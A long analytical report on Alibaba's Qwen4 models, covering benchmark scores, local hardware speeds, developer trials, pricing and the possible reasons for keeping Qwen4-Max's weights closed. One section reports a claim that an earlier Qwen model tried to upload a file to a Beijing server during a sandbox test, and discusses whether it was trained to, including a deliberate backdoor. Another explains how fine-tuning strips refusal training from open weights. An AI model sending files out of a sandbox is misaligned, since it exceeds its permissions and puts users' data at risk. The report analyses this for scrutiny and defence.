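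The launch coverage gave a stronger impression. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. The individual scores are more mixed:

| Test | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

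Qwen4-Max leads Opus by 1.5 points on DeepSWE, a margin small enough to disappear with a different harness. Its deficits on Terminal-Bench are 11 and almost 19 points. It came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's launch results. Alibaba deserves some credit for publishing the other 12, which it could have left out. Those 12 results make its figures easier to believe and, like the index, place the model behind the leaders on most kinds of work.

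Alibaba's clearest evidence of progress is a lower cost per task. On Work360, its internal test of office tasks, the average task cost $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max and $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, a reduction of 62%. Alibaba attributes this to the new model doing more work with fewer tokens, though a lower price per token would also reduce the cost. Because the test is internal, outsiders can't repeat it or see whether the cheaper answers were as good. Artificial Analysis measured $10.03 per task for Qwen3.8-Max on its own set of tasks, so its figure for Qwen4-Max on the same set would be a useful check.

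Public arenas, where people vote between anonymous answers, also rank Qwen4-Max. These rankings are independent of Alibaba and reflect real users' requests. They best measure what a person can judge at a glance, such as whether a web page looks good. Voters are less likely to notice a wrong figure late in a long report or a security hole in a program. The rankings therefore complement the index as evidence of what users like, but they can't replace a test that runs the program.

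### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these results are for English text tasks. Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately and leaves them out of the index. Readers therefore can't tell from the small model's score of 25 how well it follows a video, and can tell little about how well it writes Chinese, which many of its users will want it to do.

The index also does not measure how consistently a model performs. Artificial Analysis repeats some tests three or five times and averages the results. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks gets the same average as one that solves every task half the time, but only the first is suitable for unattended work, because its owner can learn which tasks to give it. The compressed copies that people run on laptops have no published index score.

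The index's largest gap is in testing the million-token context window that Alibaba advertises for both models. Its only test of long documents is GDP.pdf, which has a weight of 5%. The test's 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages in total, or about 46 pages each if every task has its own document. A million tokens would fill well over a thousand pages. The agentic tests involve billions of tokens, but mostly because the model rereads the same history many times, which doesn't show that it can handle a single text of a million tokens.

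A proper test would place several related facts far apart in a very long text and ask a question that requires all of them. It would repeat this at lengths such as 100,000, 500,000 and a million tokens to see where the answers begin to fail. It would also include questions that depend on thousands of scattered entries, a likely weak point of Qwen4's sparse attention. Outsiders could run this test on both models, but only the smaller, open model would let them check whether the indexer had missed the relevant passages.

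## What developers reported in the first days

Within hours of the release on 4 December, people were running Qwen4-35B-A3B on their own computers and posting the results. Their posts cover things that benchmark tables leave out, such as how fast the model runs on an ordinary graphics card and how hard it is to install. The posts are weaker evidence of quality, because most of the people posting are enthusiasts and those whose installation failed may not post. A few days is also too short to find a fault that occurs once in a hundred tasks. Qwen4-Max has no comparable reports because nobody can run it at home.

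### Speeds on home hardware

智东西 reported that one developer got 123.3 tokens per second running Unsloth's 4-bit copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a 24 GB graphics card from 2020. Mark Bartlett got about 127 on the same type of card, according to InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*. Other owners of that card can probably expect similar speeds.

Bartlett wrote down his predictions before running anything and reports that four were wrong. His 4-bit download was 35 GB, including an 11.5 GB n-gram table. He left the table in ordinary memory or on a solid-state drive, and the rest filled 22.3 of the graphics card's 24 GiB. When he forced the table onto the card too, the model ran 60 times slower, which would mean about two tokens per second on the RTX 3090. This is an easy mistake to make because putting more of a model on the graphics card usually makes it faster.

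Some people got higher speeds from more expensive machines. RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026) lists 163.8 tokens per second for two linked cards, and RigBase's *RTX PRO 6000* (2026) lists 210.3 for a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. RigBase collects such results and checks them against the original posts but doesn't repeat the measurements.

Among the slowest systems reported was a home-built one with two 16 GB Intel Arc Pro B50 cards. A user called AAS described it in *Qwen4-35B-A3B – Wer setzt es bereits lokal ein?* (2026), a thread on the forum of the German hardware site ComputerBase. In the table, a dash marks an unknown setting.

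| Hardware | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8 | 210.3 | RigBase |
| Two RTX 3090s | 4 for the experts, 8 for the n-gram table | 163.8 | RigBase |
| RTX 3090 | 4 | About 127 | InsiderLLM |
| RTX 3090 | 4 | 123.3 | 智东西 |
| RTX 3090 and RTX 5060 Ti, 200,000-token context | Presumably 4 | 84.8 | 智东西 |
| Two V100s | – | 79.5 | 智东西 |
| Mac | – | 60 to 77 | Aleinikov |
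| RTX 3060 (12 GB) | – | 34 | InsiderLLM |
| Two Arc Pro B50s | 4 | 23.6 | ComputerBase |

These figures don't rank the hardware fairly, because the software and settings differ. The RTX PRO 6000 result, for example, relies on a drafting method that guesses several tokens ahead. The model's own prediction module does something similar. *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that Hugging Face measured 22% faster generation with this module on an Apple M5 running a 4-bit copy.

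Most people read four or five words per second, so even the Intel cards generate text faster than their owners can read it. The extra speed matters when the model reasons at length before answering or works through a long programming task on its own.

### Long prompts and electricity

AAS tested the model on the same machine with a short prompt and a long one, and found little slowdown. The model generated 23.6 tokens per second after 64 tokens of input and 23.1 after 45,000, a drop of about 2%. The 84.8 tokens per second at a context of 200,000 tokens is weaker evidence that the model stays fast on long texts, because that system had a second card and the context length may be the size of the window rather than the amount of text in it.

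The design makes this plausible. The model card, which PyTorchKR reproduces, lists 30 layers with a fixed-size state and only ten with a growing cache. (The card also lists four gated residual paths, so the small model does share that part of Max's design.)

The Intel cards took 30 to 35 seconds to read a 45,000-token prompt before writing the first word, at 1,296 tokens per second in one run and 1,514 in another. The RTX PRO 6000 reads a 32,000-token prompt in just over a second. It writes about nine times as fast as the Intel cards but reads roughly twenty times as fast, and both speeds matter for working through large code projects.

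AAS also measured the two cards' combined power draw at about 88 watts while writing, or roughly one kilowatt-hour per million tokens, not counting the rest of the computer. Many European households pay around 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Alibaba charges 36 US cents per million output tokens on its Singapore price list, according to PyTorchKR, so this machine saves almost nothing on writing, even ignoring the price of the cards. It does better on reading, which takes only about a fiftieth of a kilowatt-hour per million tokens and for which Alibaba charges 6 cents.

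A hosting company can charge so little because it serves many people at once. In Hugging Face's test, one H200 data-centre processor generated about 330 tokens per second for a single user and about 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous requests. Each request still got around 42 tokens per second, more than AAS gets at home.

### Software support and early faults

On launch day, 智东西 listed eight tools that already supported the model. They included llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on home computers, and Ollama, which does much the same with less setup. The list also included MLX-VLM, which is for Apple's chips, and vLLM and SGLang, which are mainly for servers with many users.

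Some of this support was still unfinished. On 6 December, PyTorchKR found that vLLM supported the model only in its development version and in a special Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs. SGLang also had an image, but its developers had not yet merged the necessary changes into the main program. A company that installs only stable releases would have had to wait. Home users had an easier time because Unsloth offered ready-made files for llama.cpp and MLX. Owners of Intel cards may have needed more skill, since AAS used a test version of Intel's OpenVINO software and patched it himself.

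Unsloth documented one early fault in llama.cpp's server. The server has two settings that control reasoning, and one is on by default. If a user sets only the other to "off", the settings conflict and the server returns an error. Unsloth reproduced this on an RTX 5090, a Mac with an M5 Max chip and an Nvidia RTX Spark, and gave two workarounds. The fault is minor, but a new user could easily conclude that the model is broken.

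Ollama's developers also had to adjust their reasoning controls. A few days after the launch, they changed the options that the program advertises for Qwen4 (Ainaptic, *Ollama updates Qwen4 controls in a preview release*, 2026). The change was only in a pre-release, so people on the stable version didn't have it yet.

The reasoning setting can determine whether a model is useful or exasperating. In August, Willison asked Qwen 3.8 27B, an older dense model, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle (*Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, 2026). It took 21 minutes and used 22,276 tokens on reasoning to produce a drawing of 3,223 tokens. On his first attempts, reasoning alone had filled the default context of 8,192 tokens.

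That model defaulted to the highest reasoning level, xhigh, and wrote about 20 tokens per second on his machine. At the speeds Aleinikov gives for a Mac, Qwen4-35B-A3B would write the same amount of text in about six minutes. It should also need to write less, because its default reasoning level is one lower and Alibaba says it reasons more briefly at every level, though that claim has not yet been independently confirmed.

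### One work task, two models

Software developer Mikael (2026) describes the most detailed trial of the new model in *Local LLM Development is here?*. He had to build a feature at work that involved both an application's interface and its server. He expected the work to take one to two hours with his usual AI tools and six to eight without them.

He built it twice, once with Qwen4-35B-A3B on his laptop and once with GPT Terra 6.1, an OpenAI model that Microsoft's Copilot service had picked automatically. He gave both models the same prompt asking for a plan. He had each one implement its plan, reviewed the code himself, and had the model fix the problems he found. Finally, he ran Copilot's automatic review on both versions.

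| | Qwen4-35B-A3B | GPT Terra 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 min 30 s | 5 min |
| Implementation | 89 min | 58 min |
| Corrections he had to ask for | 10 | 4 |
| Problems in the final review | 2, both in security | 0 |
| Cost of the task | No fee | About $2 |

Qwen generated text about as fast as GPT did, so the extra half hour was spent on corrections. Mikael attributes these to gaps in his own instructions, which GPT was better at filling with sensible guesses. He thinks a more complete prompt would have made the results much closer. Both security problems arose at the planning stage, when Qwen left out checks that GPT had included.

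A better prompt would help only with what the developer remembers to ask for. A missing security check is often one the developer forgot to request, so relying on the user to prevent it is risky. Mikael's other suggestion, to have GPT write the plan and Qwen carry it out, addresses this more directly. He thinks it could cut token spending by 80%, but he hasn't tried it.

Mikael's test was a single run of one task. He doesn't say which version he built first, and the second would have benefited from what he learned building the first. He points out that Copilot's review runs on a GPT model, which may have been lenient with GPT's code. *Qwen4 35B A3Bを開発タスクで検証* (2026), from the Japanese site Local Model Watch, lists other details missing from his account, including the laptop's specifications, the quantization, the context length and the prompts. If he ran a heavily compressed copy, a less compressed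 one might have needed fewer corrections.

Still, his sympathies make the result more believable. He wants local models to win, both for privacy and because he expects cloud prices to rise sharply, and he is critical of the owners of AI companies. Even so, he reports that the local model was slower and less safe. He also reports that it finished within the time he had expected, and hours sooner than he could have done the work alone.

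Cost is a weaker argument. His laptop cost $6,000, as much as 3,000 such tasks on GPT, and he says he would gladly pay $2 a day to save 30 minutes.

### Pelicans, photographers and trees

智东西 tested the model on visual programming, first asking for a web page with a 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model wrote a complete page with a moving camera and a background that had depth, but the pelican and bicycle still looked like flat illustrations. This is a well-known informal test, so a lab could easily have trained for it.

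In the other trial, the journalists uploaded a news photograph of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, surrounded by reporters at a hearing, and asked for an animated GIF of the scene. The model can't produce GIF files, so it wrote an animated web page instead, showing a cartoon of Huang seated in the middle with cameras packed around him. The cartoon got the main figures and the layout right but greatly simplified the people and equipment.

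This shows that the model can turn the layout of a busy photograph into working code. 智东西 gave neither task to another model and published no times, so it's hard to tell how unusual that is. One developer on X had the model build a pixel-style 3D scene of trees and found it clearly better at this than Inkling 2 Mini, though that comparison rests on one person's taste and one picture.

### Problems that take months to show up

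Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, wrote in June about the earlier 27B and 35B-A3B models, after using local models in his small software company. He says the RTX 6000 Pro he bought, a workstation graphics card, paid for itself within two or three months. He had lost patience with posts that called these models nearly as good as Claude Opus, Anthropic's large closed model.

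Despite the savings, Ellis would not run the models unsupervised. They sometimes repeated the same text endlessly or output made-up information. Both problems were worst in copies compressed to fit on a consumer graphics card.

Alibaba may have fixed this in Qwen4. But most of the speeds in the table come from 4-bit copies, and a speed test lasts a few minutes, which is too short to show whether a compressed model that writes 127 tokens per second will still be making progress after two hours. Mikael's trial is the only one here close to a real working session, and he was checking the output throughout.

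AAS was more modest in his praise than the posts that annoyed Ellis. He would put the quality at the level of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, in many of his tests. He meant this as high praise for a model running on two fairly cheap cards. He hopes to move many of his simpler tasks from cloud services to his own machine.

### Reactions to the closed and the open release

Many developers were looking forward to a "Qwen4-27B" even before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, according to 智东西, which cites comments under the launch announcement as examples. Faisal writes that the open-source community had been asking since launch day whether there would be an open Qwen4, though this is a reporter's summary of the mood.

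In these accounts, developers were more impatient for a smaller model than angry that Max's weights weren't released. This makes sense for hobbyists, who could never have run Max. Organisations that could have run it had more to complain about, but comment sections are a poor source for their views.

Reactions to the December release were warm. One person on X, about to go to sleep, promised to download the model first thing in the morning. Another called it the Christmas present they most wanted. The owner of the two V100s, which are data-centre cards from 2017, found the model absurdly fast and saw plenty of room to make it faster. Unsloth called it the strongest model of its size, but the company had early access from Alibaba and makes tools for running such models, so it is not a neutral judge.

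The people who wanted a dense 27B model didn't get one. In August, Willison had called 27B "an excellent size" for a reasonably powerful laptop. His 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B was 17 GB, which leaves about 7 GB free on a 24 GB card for the context and everything else. Bartlett's 4-bit copy of the new model left less than 2 GiB free on such a card and needed another 11.5 GB outside the card's memory for the table.

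The new model offers speed in return, and it scores better than the old dense model on most of Alibaba's tests. But a dense Qwen4 would have the same newer training, and Alibaba hasn't said whether the models still to come include a 27B.

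## Possible reasons for keeping Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba gave no reason at launch for withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max. The most obvious motive would be to remain the only company selling access to the model. Alibaba may also worry about misuse or want to protect a technical lead. But all three motives existed in August, when it published the weights of the equally large Qwen3.8-Max. Either something changed in the next three months, or the August release was an exception and Alibaba went back to selling its best model only as a service without needing a new reason.

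### What Alibaba has said

As PyTorchKR noted, Alibaba's launch post did not mention Max's weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) gave no reason for withholding them either.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), spoke to financial analysts three days later, on 19 November. Press reports of the call cover chips, revenue and the pace of new models. They don't quote him on the weights, but they leave out most of a long call, so an analyst may have asked. The most relevant remark reported was his answer to a question about whether applications or models would matter more. According to *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高* (陈, 2026), Wu doubted that an app without a distinctive, stronger model could keep its users for long, because people can easily replace one app with another if both run on the same model.

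Wu's argument is a reason to have a model that competitors can't use. With Max's weights, another company could build a rival to QwenWork, Alibaba's office assistant, or to its coding tool Qoder, on the same model. But Wu was talking about apps, so applying his argument to the weights is an inference.

Jordamøn reported in April that Alibaba's stated policy was to keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying customers. Alibaba broke with that policy four months later by releasing Qwen3.8-Max as an open model, and Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* called the release a "strategic pivot". The Qwen4 releases match the April policy.

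According to Digital Today, Qwen researcher Chujie Zheng wrote on X that building a state-of-the-art flagship always comes first, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models is not particularly important or urgent. This would explain why Max came out before the small model, but not why Alibaba kept Max's weights closed.

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a committed supporter of open source, left in early 2026, and some observers speculated that Alibaba would then put revenue first. His departure can't fully explain why Qwen4-Max is closed, because Alibaba opened its first Max model after he left.

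### How other hosts can undercut a lab

A lab that sells access to its own model has to recover the cost of developing and running it, while a company that downloads the weights only has to recover the cost of running it.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on training and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. It needs $1 per million tokens just to recover the training cost. If running the model costs another 50 cents per million, the lab has to charge $1.50 to break even. A rival host with the same machines can charge 60 cents and make a profit. If the lab matches that price and still sells all 100 trillion tokens, it recovers only $10 million of its $100 million. (These figures are invented, and real hosts differ in how efficiently they run a model.)

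When Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max, it was better protected than the lab in this example, because larger hosts needed Alibaba's permission and smaller ones could sell only the reduced, downloadable version.

It is unclear whether hosts undercut Alibaba on Qwen3.8-Max between August and November. To find out, we would need the prices they charged in those months and Alibaba's own sales of the model. Alibaba's published revenue combines all its AI products, so a loss on one of them would not show up there.

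Alibaba's licences are the best available hint that it worries about other hosts. It restricted hosts in the licence for Qwen3.8-Max and tightened that restriction for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and it would have had little reason to do either if it didn't mind the competition.

But Alibaba could have published Qwen4-Max under the stricter Flash-Next licence. Banks and universities could then have run it themselves, while every commercial host would have needed permission. Competition from hosts is therefore not enough to explain why Alibaba published nothing, unless it also wanted the banks as API customers or doubted that it could enforce the licence against hosts in other countries.

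### The prices of the two models

On launch day, MapleHill Labs' *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price comparison site, listed Alibaba as the only provider of Qwen4-Max. The table below gives prices per million tokens, using the page's dollar prices for the two flagships and the yuan prices 智东西 reports for the small model. The dollar equivalents use 智东西's exchange rate of about 6.67 yuan to the dollar.

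| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | 1 million new input and 100,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, September version | $2.00 | About $0.25 | $6.00 | $2.60 |
| Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $1.95 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 0.4 yuan ($0.06) | 0.02 yuan ($0.003) | 2.4 yuan ($0.36) | 0.64 yuan ($0.10) |

(The cached price of the older flagship comes from PyTorchKR's report that Alibaba cut this price by 70%.)

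The request in the last column costs about 20 times as much on Qwen4-Max as on the small model. The small model costs about the same in China as on Alibaba's Singapore list, which gives prices in dollars. Alibaba may charge a different price for Max in China, which would change the ratio for customers who pay in yuan.

Input costs much less when an agent rereads its own history. If 90% of the million input tokens come from the cache, the request costs about 67 cents on Qwen4-Max and 4.5 cents on the small model, not counting any fee for storing the cached text. The same request would have cost about $1.03 on Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba cut the price of this kind of work by about a third, compared with a quarter for requests with only new input.

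Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with a price cut, so it probably didn't close the model simply to charge more. Although Alibaba is the only seller of Qwen4-Max, it still faces competition because customers can switch to another lab's model. The flagship also became cheaper to run. Its active parameters fell by 25%, and so did the prices of new input and output. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Alibaba passed a saving on to its customers.

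The price gap also helps explain why Alibaba could give away the small model and still sell the large one. By Alibaba's DeepSWE scores, Qwen4-Max solves about 14 more tasks per hundred than the small model. If each attempt uses a million new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, Max costs $1.85 more per attempt, or about $13 for each additional task solved. A software company whose developers earn $60 an hour would pay that to save 15 minutes of their time, while a hobbyist might prefer to try the small model again.

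Rival hosts may also sell the small model, but at 6 cents per million input tokens, Alibaba loses little profit by allowing this. The small models also bring in developers. Jordamøn reports that by January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face and built 113,000 variants of them. Digital Today attributes Qwen's growth there largely to its many smaller models, which developers can run freely. By opening the small models and selling the large one, Alibaba can get most of the publicity from openness and keep the product that customers pay most for.

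### Alibaba's cloud revenue

Alibaba's results show why paid models matter to it, though they don't show that releasing Max's weights would have cost it money. Its AI cloud and computing business took in 60.973 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) in the July to September quarter, 53% more than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里云：单季收入突破600亿元，AI收入连续13个季度三位数增长* (2026). Sales to customers outside the Alibaba group grew by 64%, and the business had a profit margin of 14.5% before interest, taxes and amortisation.

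AI products alone brought in 17.918 billion yuan in the quarter, as 程 (2026) reports in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. That was about 29% of the cloud business's revenue. AI product revenue had at least doubled year over year for 13 quarters in a row. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) converts the quarter's amount to $2.67 billion, which fits the annual rate of more than $10 billion that 网易's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026) reported from the call.

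In the spring, FT中文网's *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that most of Alibaba's AI cloud revenue came from renting out graphics processors, so the $10 billion should not be read as income from Qwen models. "Model-as-a-service", in which customers pay to use a model, made up only a small share of cloud revenue, but it was growing quickly and Wu expected it to become a key driver of the cloud business. In May, the newspaper 陈 writes for reported that average daily revenue from tokens had grown about 15 times in five months.

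Keeping Max closed protects a business that was small in the spring but is central to Alibaba's plans. Wu aims for $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030, with a margin above 20%, according to 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026). The whole cloud business now brings in about $36 billion a year, including sales within the group, so outside sales must grow to almost three times their current level, or more. Paid models could also raise the margin if customers pay more for an answer from a scarce model than they would to rent a processor for the time it takes to produce one.

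Alibaba also needs cash. Its capital spending rose 60% in the quarter and pushed its free cash flow (the money left after such investment) further below zero, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Wu left the full-year target for annual recurring revenue unchanged on the call, ITBear's *阿里吴泳铭谈MaaS与新模型节奏 全年ARR目标不变* (2026) reported.

The growth figures are some evidence that openness was not hurting sales. Cloud growth rose to 53%, from the 45% that Alibaba (2026) had reported for the previous three months, even though the weights of Qwen3.8-Max were public for the last seven weeks of the quarter. The open release did not damage the cloud business as a whole, but Alibaba may still have lost some API customers because of it. Strong growth in processor rental could easily hide a fall in model sales.

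### Alibaba's own chips

Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) summarises the view, which the company's chairman gave in February, that "full-stack" companies have an advantage over companies that only make models. Full-stack companies also own the layers around their models, such as a cloud service. By Tsai's reasoning, Alibaba can afford to publish models because it can rent computers to the people who run them, while a company that only makes models has trouble earning anything from an open one.

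Alibaba has since added chips from its subsidiary T-Head to its stack. T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February, and more than 60% of those in use served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. On the November call, Wu said that Alibaba was already training the next Qwen model on T-Head chips and that Bailian, its model services platform, was running models on Chinese-made chips. 智东西 reports that Alibaba also plans to serve Qwen4-35B-A3B at large scale on T-Head's Zhenwu chips.

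The current Zhenwu chip is the M890. The next one, the V900, goes into mass production in the first quarter of 2027. A third, the J900, is due in 2028 according to 第一财经, though Global Times gives 2027 for both. Wu expects combining Alibaba's own chips and models to lower the cost of computing.

If he is right, the chips should make other hosts less of a threat to Alibaba. A host that rents Nvidia processors at market prices would find it hard to undercut a company that makes its own. This fits Alibaba's preparations to compete on price with anyone else who hosts the small model. By this logic, Alibaba might find it easier to open a Max model in 2028 than in 2026.

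Alibaba's computing capacity may be limited for now. Global Times reports Wu as saying that expansion in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of new models "more controllable", which suggests that a shortage affects it now. A company short of machines loses less when customers go to another host, because it might not have been able to serve them anyway. But it also has a strong reason to use its limited machines for the highest-paying work, and a model that nobody else can sell is well suited to that.

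### Safety as a reason

Safety is a serious argument for keeping a very capable model closed, because a lab can't take back weights it has published. If someone later discovers that the model gives real help with a dangerous task, the lab can release a corrected version, but the old files will keep circulating.

People with the weights can also remove many of the safeguards. Models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, and anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less computing than the original training. A lab that hosts its own model can add protections outside the weights. It can check requests and answers with separate filters, block customers who misuse the service, and fix a weakness for everyone at once.

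Alibaba emphasised safety at the launch. Stan reports that it kept training data on defensive cyber security work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data intended to improve skill at attacks. Stan also reports that Alibaba added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

If Alibaba published Max's weights, filtering would probably hold up better than safety training. Safety training teaches a model to withhold what it may still know, so further training can often undo it. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the skill at all, so someone who wanted the skill would have to teach it, which takes good data and more work. The cyber filtering would therefore be useful in an open model too, and gives no special reason to keep Max closed.

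Maldonado (2026), in *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-Max con 2,4 billones de parámetros*, describes Alibaba's filtering as removing offensive capabilities, but the company removed data, and some of the capabilities may remain. A model that can find a flaw to fix it can already do much of an attacker's work. Tests on realistic attack tasks would show how much of this ability is left.

It is unclear whether Qwen4-35B-A3B has the same protections. Alibaba has said that the smaller Qwen4 models come from the same generation of training methods, which could include the filtered data and the safety training. But 智东西's report on the model, which covers its design, scores, prices and licence, mentions neither. This matters more for the small model than for Max, because Alibaba cannot place a filter in front of a copy on somebody's laptop. The small model is less capable, so it should be less useful for causing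 harm. Outsiders can at least test it, as released and after further training.

Safety may have been a reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed, but on the present evidence it probably wasn't the main one. Alibaba discussed safety at length without connecting it to the decision to withhold the weights, even though a safety reason would have sounded better than a commercial one. It had also published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max three months earlier, so safety would explain the difference only if Qwen4-Max were more dangerous in some important way. Qwen4-Max is certainly more capable, but higher scores on office work and programming don't show that it gives more help with weapons or attacks.

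### The file bound for Beijing

In late October, the Canadian AI company Cohere raised a different kind of risk. It said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open preview of the Qwen4 design, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandbox test, Stan reports. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can act without affecting real systems.

A model acts only through its harness, so the finding means that the model wrote a command to upload the file. It's important to know why, because the possible reasons call for very different responses. If Alibaba trained the model in an environment that stored files on Alibaba's servers, it may have learned to do the same everywhere. Alternatively, it may have made up a plausible address, or someone may have deliberately trained it to send files to the address it used. A single attempt can't distinguish between these possibilities.

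Cohere sells models to businesses and competes with Alibaba, so it stood to benefit from the story. But anyone can check its claim by downloading Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and running it a thousand times in a sandbox, with and without files that look confidential, to see how often it attempts an upload and where to. In the meantime, a sensible precaution is to block the model's internet access or restrict it to a short list of addresses.

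Stan presents Alibaba's new safety measures as following scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, such as the Cohere report. But that report can't have caused the main measures. It came out about two weeks before the preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, and Alibaba must have chosen most of the training data long before then. Filtering out attack data and training against weapons risks also wouldn't stop a model from uploading a file to the wrong server.

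The incident doesn't explain the closed weights well either. Alibaba went on to publish Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is, like Flash-Next, a small open model for agents, and gave it a freer licence. If the incident had made the company wary of publishing models, we would expect it to have held this one back. Keeping Max closed also doesn't help customers who worry about their files reaching a server in China, because every request to Max goes to Alibaba's machines by design.

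### Protecting a technical lead

Published weights can help competitors build their own models. From the files, competitors can see how the model's parts are arranged and how large each one is. They can also train the model further for their own purposes, or use it as a teacher for a new one. A teacher is most useful when the new model can learn from the probability it gives to every possible next token, not only from the token it chooses, and anyone with the weights can calculate all of these probabilities.

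Alibaba has itself used this kind of access to test a competitor's model. According to PyTorchKR, its text-prediction test of Qwen4-Max's base version also covered DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Such a test needs the model's probabilities, so competitors can't run it on Qwen4-Max as long as Alibaba keeps the weights private.

Alibaba is unlikely to have kept Qwen4-Max closed to protect the architecture, since it published the design in August with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and again in December with Qwen4-35B-A3B. Whatever it is protecting must be the result of the expensive training, including anything new in the data or methods that a competitor could extract from the weights.

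Competitors can still copy some of Qwen4-Max's abilities through a closed API by sending it a large number of questions and training their own models on the answers, even if Alibaba's terms forbid it. But they have to pay for every token, and Alibaba can look for suspicious accounts and block them.

The size of the lead Alibaba would be protecting depends on the competitor. Qwen4-Max trails the best American models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on some important tests, so the developers of those models would learn less from an open release. Weaker labs would gain more, as would app companies without a strong model of their own, which are the companies in Wu's argument about replaceable apps. Protecting a technical lead is therefore hard to separate from the commercial explanation, since Alibaba profits from the lead mainly by selling services that others can't match.

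### A later release

Alibaba might also be keeping the weights closed only temporarily. A new model is most valuable in its first months, before competitors catch up. Alibaba could sell exclusive access during that period and publish the weights once it has a successor. The next generation is already in training, so Qwen4-Max's commercial value could fall quickly.

Alibaba has not announced a plan to release Qwen4-Max's weights after replacing it, and it never released those of older Max models. An old flagship still has some commercial value because customers who have built products on it may keep paying for months. Alibaba would also have to prepare the files and documentation for a release, and developers would probably be more interested in a newer small model.

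A delay could also serve safety by giving Alibaba time to see how people misuse the hosted model before deciding whether to release weights it could not take back. The release date alone would therefore not show Alibaba's motive. If Alibaba released the weights soon after launching a successor, with no new safety results, a commercial motive would be the better explanation. Caution would be a better explanation if Alibaba had first published tests for dangerous abilities.

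### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The commercial explanation currently has the most support. It fits the April policy, the licences aimed at competitors, Wu's remarks and the need for cash. This evidence is all circumstantial, and the explanation doesn't account well for what Alibaba did in August. Perhaps Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max to draw attention in a market where Moonshot's open Kimi K3 was ahead, then found that this did not bring in enough customers. Alibaba's internal sales figures could confirm or refute that.

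Other evidence may become public:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition from other hosts | Hosts sold Qwen3.8-Max far below Alibaba's price, and its own sales of the model fell | Few hosts offered the model, or Alibaba's sales kept rising |
| Safety | Tests in which Max gives substantial help with attacks or weapons and the earlier open models do not | Alibaba opens an equally capable model without new safeguards |
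| Technical lead | Alibaba publishes Max once its successor is out | Max stays closed long after open models have passed it |
| Return to the April policy | The next Max is closed too, while smaller models keep coming | Alibaba opens the next Max at launch |

Alibaba could license Qwen4-Max to other cloud companies for a share of their revenue, and whether it does so would be the best evidence of why it keeps the model closed. Licensing would solve most of the problem of being undercut, because every host would help pay for the training. It would do much less for safety, since more companies would hold the weights and there would be more places to steal them from. If Alibaba offered such licences widely, safety could hardly be its main reason. If it refused even hosts willing to pay well, the fear of being undercut would not be enough to explain the decision.

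## How other Chinese labs decide which weights to publish

Alibaba has not explained how it decides which Qwen weights to publish. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, explained its own new conditions on 3 December, the day before Qwen4-35B-A3B came out. Under these conditions, it may withhold the weights of a future model that matches the world's best in a dangerous ability. DeepSeek's cheap open models became famous in early 2025, when they shocked investors and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

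Alibaba already keeps its flagship closed and publishes the weights of lesser models, while DeepSeek would do so only if a flagship failed its safety conditions.

### Seven labs compared

The table shows recent top models from seven other Chinese labs. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry. The last column includes releases from 2025 to show what each lab was willing to publish before.

| Lab | Recent top model | Weights public? | Licence | Other open models |
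|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (V4 came out on 24 April 2026) | Yes | Mostly MIT | – |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 and K3.1 Pro (by November 2026) | – | – | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
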